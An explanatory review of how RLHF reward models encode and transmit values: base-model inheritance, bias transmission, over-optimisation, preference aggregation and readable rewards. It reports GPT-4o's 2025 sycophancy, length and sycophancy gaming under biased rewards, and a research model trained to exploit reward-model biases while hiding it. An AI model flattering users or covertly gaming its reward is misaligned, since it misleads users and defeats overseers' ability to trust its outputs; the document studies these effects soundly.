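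Memorisation was also greatest for pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. The reward models' predictions for these pairs improved the most after training on them, even though memorisation was least useful there because the pairs should be easy to judge from general rules. This is partly by design for PRISM, because its training objective used the size of the raters' preference, but the researchers found the same pattern for COMMUNITY, where they didn't use it. They suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which a model can keep lowering by widening the gap between two responses' scores even after it ranks them correctly.

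Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that all these findings are associations. A direct test would be to have one language model rewrite all the responses in the same style and then retrain the reward model. The estimates of performance on each unseen pair are also noisy because they come from only five reward models, although a smaller experiment with a larger Llama model gave similar results. Every reward model in the study came from the Llama family, so it's unclear whether another base model would pick up the same patterns.

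### From single words to longer answers

The evidence for inherited values comes almost entirely from how reward models rank single words, and it doesn't show how they would score whole paragraphs of advice. If someone asks whether to take a better job in another city, a Llama-based reward model might give a higher score to an answer that stresses independence, and a Gemma-based one to an answer that stresses staying close to family. But a paragraph's score isn't the sum of the scores of its words, and accuracy, tone, length and layout could easily matter more than a modest difference in how the models rank "freedom" and "love".

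The longer high-scoring answers that Christian and colleagues published in 2025 all came from one Gemma-based model, so they can't show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer answers. Reward models may also be least reliable on very short answers, which are the kind the word rankings use. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the preferred responses in PRISM that reward models predicted least accurately were brief, and some were only one word long.

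A fairly simple experiment would settle this. Researchers could write several hundred pairs of answers to ordinary requests for advice, matched for length, quality and style, with one answer in each pair appealing to independence and the other to relationships. They could then score the pairs with the Llama-based and Gemma-based models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data and have since released. If the two families scored different versions higher, the difference would have to come from the base models. Asking people to judge the same pairs would show which family, if either, is closer to human preferences.

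## Whether the valuations reach the trained language model

A preference in a reward model may not appear in the language model trained with it. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, so its final preferences depend on both the reward and the preferences it started with.

Suppose a starting model answers the "greatest thing" question with "love" 30% of the time and "freedom" 10% of the time, and the reward model scores "love" at 1 and "freedom" at 2. In the ideal solution to KL-penalised training, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). With β = 1,

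odds of "love" to "freedom" = (0.30 / 0.10) · exp(1 − 2) ≈ 3 × 0.37 ≈ 1.1

The odds fall from 3:1 to about 1.1:1, so the better-rewarded word still comes second. The probabilities also depend on the other answers' scores, which this table assumes are all 0.

| β | "love" | "freedom" | All other answers | Odds of "love" to "freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
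| 1 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 27% | 66% | 7% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 13% | 86% | 1% | 0.15 |

At β = 1, "love" becomes more common even though the reward model prefers "freedom", because both words beat the other answers. Somebody who looked only at the trained model would see "love" in first place, and more often than before, and could easily conclude that the reward favoured it. Stronger optimisation gives the reward more weight. In general, y₂ overtakes y₁ when

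β · [r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)] > log[π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

which in this example means a β above log 3, or about 1.1.

The starting model's preferences can also reinforce the reward model's. If the reward model had scored "love" at 2 and "freedom" at 1, the odds of "love" over "freedom" would have risen from 3:1 to about 8:1. A developer who builds the reward model and the language model from the same family may therefore count an inherited value twice.

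Christian and colleagues write that the differences they found between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models carry over to the language models that optimise for them. But their evidence is each reward model's ten highest-scoring tokens, not the behaviour of a trained language model. Testing the claim would take at least four training runs, with a Llama and a Gemma language model each trained once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one. Comparing the four results would separate the effect of the reward model from that of the starting language model.

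### Which differences in score matter

Scores for code fragments have little effect on training because the starting model almost never produces such fragments. At β = 1, a fragment it produces once in a trillion answers would need to score 26.4 points higher than "love" to become the more likely answer. That is nearly twice the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens in Ray2333's Gemma-based reward model. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model using responses the model produces during training, and it would practically never produce this fragment.

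Among responses the model does produce, scoring one too high usually does more damage than scoring it too low. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on reward models that grade individual steps of reasoning, attributes this to the exponential in the solution. Suppose a bad response has a starting probability of 1%, all the other responses score the same, and β = 1. If the reward model scores the bad response 3 points too high, its probability rises to about 17%. Scoring it 3 points too low reduces its probability by less than one percentage point, to 0.05%.

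Scoring a response too low matters when the response is common. The same 3-point error lowers the probability of a good response from 30% to about 2%. If a word for a minority group lowers the score of a whole paragraph, training could make the model avoid paragraphs it would otherwise often write.

### Following a bias through training

In one of the clearest tests, Liu and colleagues took a biased reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and made an edited copy that relied less on features such as length and sycophancy. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train two language models with each version. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the results, scoring quality from 1 to 10. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

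| Language model | Reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

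For each language model, the last two rows differ only in the reward, so the biases in the original reward model probably caused most of the extra verbosity. The same reward model added 57 words to Qwen's average answer but 17 to Llama's, perhaps because Llama's answers were already longer. The differences in sycophancy are small, and some could be due to chance because there is only one set of results per condition.

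Fein and colleagues tested selection instead of training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a bias in the reward model can only affect which of those responses is picked. With 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across their five reward models. Removing the length direction from the reward models reduced it to 0.04. On school mathematics problems, the same correction reduced the correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

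These correlations are much smaller than the DeBERTa-based model's 0.61 on RewardBench 2, but that model is the most length-biased of the five, and its figure pools answers to different prompts. One model's answers to a single prompt probably also vary less in length than the answers in a mixed dataset, so a length bias would affect their scores less. Fein and colleagues note that they did not examine how much language models learn these biases during RLHF. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured biases of style, such as vagueness and jargon, but didn't train a language model on the biased scores either.

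Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted a preference to test whether an outsider could detect that a company had trained on users' private documents. In 1% of the training examples, they put a rare marker in the document and made the simulated feedback favour answers with a distinctive pattern, such as a short row of emoji. They then measured how much the marker raised both the reward for an answer containing the pattern and the trained model's log probability of producing the pattern.

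| Dataset | Rise in reward score | Rise in log probability | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (answering questions) | 0.48 | 0.08 | about 8% |
| QMSUM (summarising meetings) | 0.53 | 0.12 | about 13% |

The preference reached the language models, but an 8% increase in a rare habit is too small to notice by reading a few answers. Chen and colleagues divide the third column by the second and conclude that 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias survived reinforcement learning, which they describe as a "lossy transmission channel".

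That percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in log probability by a change in reward. In the ideal solution, the change in log odds is β times the reward difference. A reward difference of 0.48 should therefore change the log odds by 0.48 if β = 1, but by only 0.08 if β = 0.17, in which case nothing would have been lost. The reward measure also compares the same answer with and without the marker in the prompt, whereas training acts on differences between answers to one prompt. If the marker raised the scores of all answers equally, it would increase the measured bias without affecting the language model. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by keeping the average rewards with and without the marker close.

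They also found that transmission varies from run to run. For each dataset, they trained 50 language models with the documents and 50 without, using a different random seed and data split each time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, they detected 67% of those trained with the documents for RepliQA and 60% for QMSUM. Some models showed the planted preference strongly, while others were indistinguishable from models trained without the documents. A developer who checks a single training run could therefore miss a bias that the next run would produce.

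### Over-optimisation

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic account of what happens when training pushes too hard on a reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimised for the score of a smaller one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that the smaller model's score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

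Watching for the point where real quality starts to drop, as this account suggests, may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on the original reward model, Qwen's judged quality rose from 4.24 to 4.29, while its verbosity score rose from 0.53 to 0.74. Someone tracking only overall quality would have missed the increase in verbosity. Detecting such a habit requires measuring it separately, and probing the reward model can suggest which habits to measure.

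*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure towards others. This is plausible because a language model that can no longer gain reward by writing more may still gain it by using bold type or sounding confident. Liu and colleagues didn't find this effect in the two habits they tracked, verbosity and sycophancy, which were both lower with their edited reward than with the original. But they edited several features at once, and a new habit could have appeared among features they didn't grade.

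It's unclear how much these effects matter in commercial systems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how a systematic shift in raters' judgments could enter a reward model and then change how likely a language model is to give certain responses, but says the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems "remains to be measured". The best available evidence comes from developers who noticed a strange habit in a model and worked backwards to find its cause.

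### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

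OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the primary signal but 1.5 points above it on user feedback.

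- With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.5 points (−0.8 + 0.3).
- With equal weights of 0.5, it wins by 0.25 points (−0.5 + 0.75).

Probing the primary reward model would give the same reassuring result in both cases. To predict what a language model will learn, developers have to probe the weighted total that it trains on.

OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the model anyway. The trial was a particularly poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' approval.

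OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its explanation doesn't include scores from the reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. OpenAI makes a good case that the mixture of rewards caused the change, but doesn't establish how much each reward contributed.

### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select.

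The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. Its instructions were to use playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To check the reward, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score responses containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

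This is close to a probe with controlled pairs, but the responses came from ordinary training and could differ in other ways. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured goblins only because it favoured playfulness. Adding or removing only the creature and rescoring the response would separate the two effects. The 76.2% also doesn't measure how large the differences in score were.

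OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

The formula for a single round of training leaves out feedback between rounds. If developers fine-tune the next model on the last one's responses, a habit the last model learned becomes part of the new starting point, π₀. If the habit has a reward advantage of 0.5 in each round and β = 1, one round multiplies its odds by about 1.6, and four rounds by about 7.4. Even a weak preference, like the one Chen and colleagues planted, could therefore grow over several generations of models.

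OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress mentions of goblins. Probing the Nerdy reward before training might have revealed the preference, but only if somebody had thought to test for creatures or used an automated search.

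### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

To test auditing methods, researchers at Anthropic have also built a language model that exploits reward-model biases and hides that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, then used DPO to train it to prefer responses that exploited them. The researchers supplied these biases rather than finding them by probing a reward model, so the experiment isn't evidence that real reward models have them.

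The experiment does suggest another way for a preference to reach a language model. The DPO stage left out five of the biases, yet the model exploited those five more often after it. The model had been trained on documents describing them, and DPO on the other biases had taught it to produce whatever the documents described as high-scoring. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model as directly for following such descriptions, so it's uncertain whether a commercial model would do the same after training on descriptions of real reward-model biases.

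## Is the reward model the most faithful record of the norms used in training?

The norms that developers write down, the norms that raters apply and the norms that training enforces can all differ. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An assistant ought to be accurate, refer people to experts and keep patients from worrying. A reply that mentions a possible brain tumour will worry the user, and a promise that they are healthy isn't accurate, so somebody has to decide which principle gives way. "The norms used in training" could therefore mean any of these:

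- the written norms, which are the principles in the developer's guidelines or constitution
- the applied norms, which are the priorities that raters followed when they chose between replies
- the enforced norms, which are the tendencies that the reward strengthened in the language model

When Christian and colleagues called reward models the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems, they didn't separate these meanings. A record can be faithful to one set of norms and misleading about another. Four tests help to compare the candidates:

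1. It omits nothing: every norm that affected training appears in it.
2. It adds nothing: its contents come from those norms and from nowhere else.
3. It played a causal part: changing it would have changed the trained language model.
4. People can read it: somebody can find out which norms it contains.

### The case for the reward model

The argument that the reward model is the most faithful record of the norms used in training has four premises. Developers fit the reward model to people's actual judgments, then train the language model to raise its score. The KL penalty and refusal training that shape the finished language model don't affect the reward model. Written documents state only intentions, which raters still have to interpret.

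Buyl and colleagues found some evidence that the reward model is the more faithful record. They studied two datasets of safety judgments and measured how raters prioritised conflicting principles. Reward models fine-tuned on those judgments could closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but RLHF did not reliably pass the priorities on to language models. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed significantly from the raters'. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the companies behind those models presumably trained them on other judgments too.

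The first premise is true, but a reward model also contains valuations that came from its base model rather than from raters. It therefore fails the second test, though how badly it fails depends on the question.

Christian and colleagues are right that the KL penalty doesn't constrain a reward model, but a reward model has its own starting point. It also reflects norms about refusing, because raters who judged harmlessness often had to compare a refusal with a harmful answer. A reward model can't refuse, though. It scores any response, even one an assistant would never write, which is an advantage for probing it.

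A reward model may not record every norm used in training. Before reinforcement learning begins, OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and the models can learn norms from these responses without any reward. Some of a reward model's scores, such as the one for ".assertFalse", also probably never affected training.

### What a single score leaves out

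Raters disagree, but a reward model gives each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. This usually includes the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training combines these contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response a is

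BC(a) = the average, over all responses b, of P(a preferred to b)

and the fitted scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Training minimises the loss by finding scores for which every response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

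Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all other responses b

If we fix C's score at 0, the solution is about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Share that the scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

A's actual shares against B and C add up to 120%, as do its predicted shares. B's add up to 140% in both cases, so B gets the higher score even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the order of A and B depends on whether C is included.

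The ranking also depends on how often raters see each pair. With these same raters, A ties with B if they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A ranks above B if they compare the two even more often. These frequencies follow from which responses the language models happened to produce, and developers don't usually choose them with voting in mind.

A beats both of the others head to head, so voting theorists would call it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda-like rules can fail to choose such a winner, and that every way of training on preferences amounts to a collective decision rule. It also cites work by Dai and Fleisig on a limit of the voting analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast number of possible responses and changes as developers collect more data.

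Many people would call B a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the enforced norm that a compromise should beat a majority favourite came from the training method. No developer wrote it down, and no rater voted for it. The scores also no longer show that most raters prefer A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, the majority could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. The Borda totals would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who rate a product they depend on might.

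Comparisons also fail to record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, and that it is worth +20 to each of the rest. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The raters' choices already lack this information, so the reward model doesn't cause the loss.

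The researchers also tested hidden context in real data. In Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, some raters had to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together. They then used prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

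| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgments | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model isn't a faithful record of either instruction. Somebody who saw only the 25.1% might think that raters tolerated harm in a quarter of cases, when two groups of raters had been following different instructions.

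A reward model can keep some trace of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained versions that return a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that something outside the text affected the choices, but not what it was. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

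### How the alternatives compare

The table shows how the four tests apply to the usual case, in which a developer trains one reward model on human comparisons and then uses it to train a language model.

| Record | What it omits | What it adds | Causal part | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | raters' reasons, and values on which the paired responses don't differ | raters' slips | yes | only with a summary |
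| Principles extracted from the data | whatever a short list can't express | the extracting model's interpretation | no | yes |
| Constitution or specification | how to settle most conflicts | intentions that nobody enforced | through the raters or AI judges who read it | yes |
| Reward model | who disagreed and why | valuations from the base model | yes | only by probing |
| Trained language model | norms that training failed to instil | habits of the starting model | no, it is the result | only by testing |

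Of the sources listed, the reward model has the best claim to being the most faithful record of the enforced norms. The valuations it inherited from its base model don't make it less faithful, because they affect training just as much as those it learned from raters. The preference data is the better record of the applied norms, since the reward model is an imperfect copy of it.

The trained language model has the advantage of showing the norms that users actually encounter. But a pattern in its behaviour may have come from pretraining, fine-tuning, the reward or an instruction that the developer added later, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

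### Extracting principles from preference data

Nobody can read 100,000 pairs of responses and see what the raters had in common. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge compares responses using a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting with the choices and looking for the list of at most n principles that best allows a language model to reproduce them.

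The method first has a language model look at individual pairs of outputs and propose principles that would explain the rater's choice in each, such as "select the more polite output". A program then groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. Finally, a language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program keeps the principles that most often lead to the same choices the raters made.

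To test whether extracting principles could pick up norms that differ from the language model's own, Findeis and colleagues reversed every human verdict in a small dataset. Asked only for the best output, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts. Given principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the verdicts on new pairs. In a larger version of the test, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so the principles worked as a record of the norms only when a capable model applied them.

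With the original verdicts, the extracted principles performed about as well as asking for the best output. Findeis and colleagues expected this, because the language models already shared most of the raters' preferences. High agreement is therefore poor evidence for a list of principles, since a useless list might have scored as well. They also call the extracted list a "lossy" compression and say that it isn't unique, so a different list could account for the same choices.

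Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. The autoencoder represented each pair with about four active features out of 32. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. The researchers excluded questions with correct answers, such as mathematics.

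Across seven datasets, the readable features predicted with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, so the features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third might be norms that are hard to put into words, or patterns in the text that nobody would call norms.

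Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the raters can't express a preference between secular and traditional values. A reward model trained on those pairs will still score a traditional answer, and the score may well depend on its base model. The best reason to keep the data alongside the reward model is that only the data can show which valuations the raters could have influenced.

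The data can also explain a low score. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. About 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Probing a reward model trained on these pairs might show only that it penalises the topic. If the model also penalised sustainability in answers to questions about the environment, its scores would reflect a norm that the raters never applied.

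Different datasets also conflict. Voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were 31 percentage points less likely to choose a response if it refused the request, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In Anthropic's dataset, raters penalised responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two gets a reward model that averages two incompatible norms, as in the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness.

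Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs that most strongly displayed their refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in each. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of the safety items in RewardBench 2 right, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data. Random guessing gets 25%. The swap didn't measurably harm the model's other abilities. Few other findings connect a readable description of the data so directly to a reward model's behaviour.

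The data includes some information about individual raters. In Community Alignment, lists generally beat paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. They could estimate this because the dataset identifies each rater. An ordinary reward model trained on it would just score lists higher.

Movva and colleagues criticise the one-word probes of Christian and colleagues partly because the probes don't examine the data behind the reward model. That criticism is fair, but analysing the data can't replace probing. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs score "freedom" differently, and studying the pairs could not have revealed this.

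### Written constitutions

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. These are the only records in the table that anyone can read in full without special tools. They mostly leave open what to do when two good principles conflict.

Buyl and colleagues compare this freedom to the discretion of judges, who also have to weigh general principles in particular cases. Legal systems build up precedents and have ways to review decisions, but a rater only clicks on one of two responses, and the dataset usually doesn't contain the reason. The developer can then reproduce that choice in millions of conversations. The comparison exaggerates the power of any single rater, whose verdict is one among many thousands, but it fits the raters as a group.

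Written principles can directly affect training when the judge is an AI system that reads them, but somebody or something still has to set priorities among them. In an early account of its constitution, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic explained that the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it compares two responses. When principles conflicted, which one prevailed therefore depended partly on which one was drawn. Someone could know every principle in that constitution without knowing how much each one counted.

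Developers may also enforce the opposite of what they wrote. OpenAI says its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, yet in April 2025 the combined rewards it used in training produced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. On this point, the Model Spec misstated the norms that training enforced, but it correctly recorded what OpenAI intended. Without some statement of intentions, it would be hard to say that training had gone wrong.

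### When there is no single reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a reward that people can inspect. The implicit reward can take its place.

This substitute has two drawbacks. First, it requires the exact model DPO started from, because comparing against an earlier version mixes the effects of DPO with those of every stage in between. Second, it can't reveal a failure of training. When a separate reward model scores frankness highly but the language model still flatters people, the mismatch shows that something went wrong in training. An implicit reward is computed from the trained model itself, so it necessarily agrees with that model.

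With DPO, the preference data is the best record of the norms that went into training. A developer could train an ordinary reward model on the same preference pairs afterwards and probe that. This model might be an informative summary of the data, but it would fail the causal test, and it could contain valuations from its own base model that never affected the language model.

Large developers may combine many rewards. OpenAI says it chooses rewards by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. When a developer combines rewards, the record of the enforced norms has to include each reward, its weight and the prompts it applied to. For example, the reward behind ChatGPT's mentions of goblins applied only when a user had selected one particular personality.

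Another approach replaces the reward model with an AI judge and a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a general scheme in which a constitution sets out broad criteria in advance and a rubric adapts them to each prompt. A judge scores the response on each criterion, and a rule combines the scores into a reward or a preference. A complete record would need all of these parts, including every rubric the system wrote during training. The constitution alone would leave out the steps that decide how much each criterion counts.

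### Rewards that people can read

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, designed a reward to be readable. In this work from September 2026, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and revised the list over several rounds. The reward is a weighted sum:

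r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · sₖ(x, y)

where sₖ is the score that a language model gives the response on criterion k, and wₖ is that criterion's weight.

The researchers used three open language models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion). Each model scored candidate responses on the criteria and ranked them using the constitution. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted the rankings. For each new prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on these picks.

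The weights showed a conflict between the written and applied norms. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma's rankings, near zero for Qwen's, and negative for GPT-OSS's. The same document therefore led to different priorities depending on which model interpreted it.

A regression weight doesn't prove that Gemma ranked responses higher because they were sycophantic, since those responses may have had some other quality that the criteria missed. But once the weighted sum is the reward, a positive weight on sycophancy makes it an enforced norm, whatever the reason for the weight. With an ordinary reward model, researchers need controlled pairs to show that sycophancy itself is rewarded.

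The researchers could also correct the weight directly. They asked models to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy made the gap between the two ratings much smaller in all three models, including for kinds of text left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge's scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

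A second experiment shows that developers shouldn't always want the most faithful record. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations matching gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models. The rubric-based reward mostly didn't, because its criterion for discrimination measures whether a model treats people differently but not which group benefits. The ordinary reward models were therefore the more faithful record of the labels, but the rubric-based reward was closer to the constitution because it could not represent the bias.

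Rubric-based rewards have weaknesses on the other tests too. The researchers used only 89 of the 329 criteria in their experiments, mainly because the others rarely varied between responses. Behaviour that the list leaves out has no weight to inspect, but training might still encourage it indirectly. The weights are readable, but the scores come from a language model, and its interpretation of "excessively harsh" is as hard to inspect as any reward model. A preference could therefore go unnoticed in how the judge applies a criterion, just as it could in the weights of an ordinary reward model.

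The reward also came from fairly gentle training, in which the researchers selected responses from fixed sets. Gaebler and colleagues say it remains open whether a language model would learn to exploit the criteria under stronger optimisation. If it did, the weights would still show what the developers meant to reward, but would be a poorer guide to what the language model had learned.

### Who can inspect a reward model

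Christian and colleagues' 2025 claim that no major lab had openly released a reward model was too strong. NVIDIA had released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in June 2024, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released a reward model with its Tülu 3 language models that November. However, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't appear to have published the reward models used to train those systems.

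Researchers can probe a reward model with only its weights, but they need more information to judge whether it faithfully records the norms used in training. To tell whether a valuation came from the raters, they also need the preference data and the base model. To compare the written norms with those the raters applied, they also need the instructions the raters received.

For the most widely used assistants, outsiders have only the published specification and the behaviour of the finished model.
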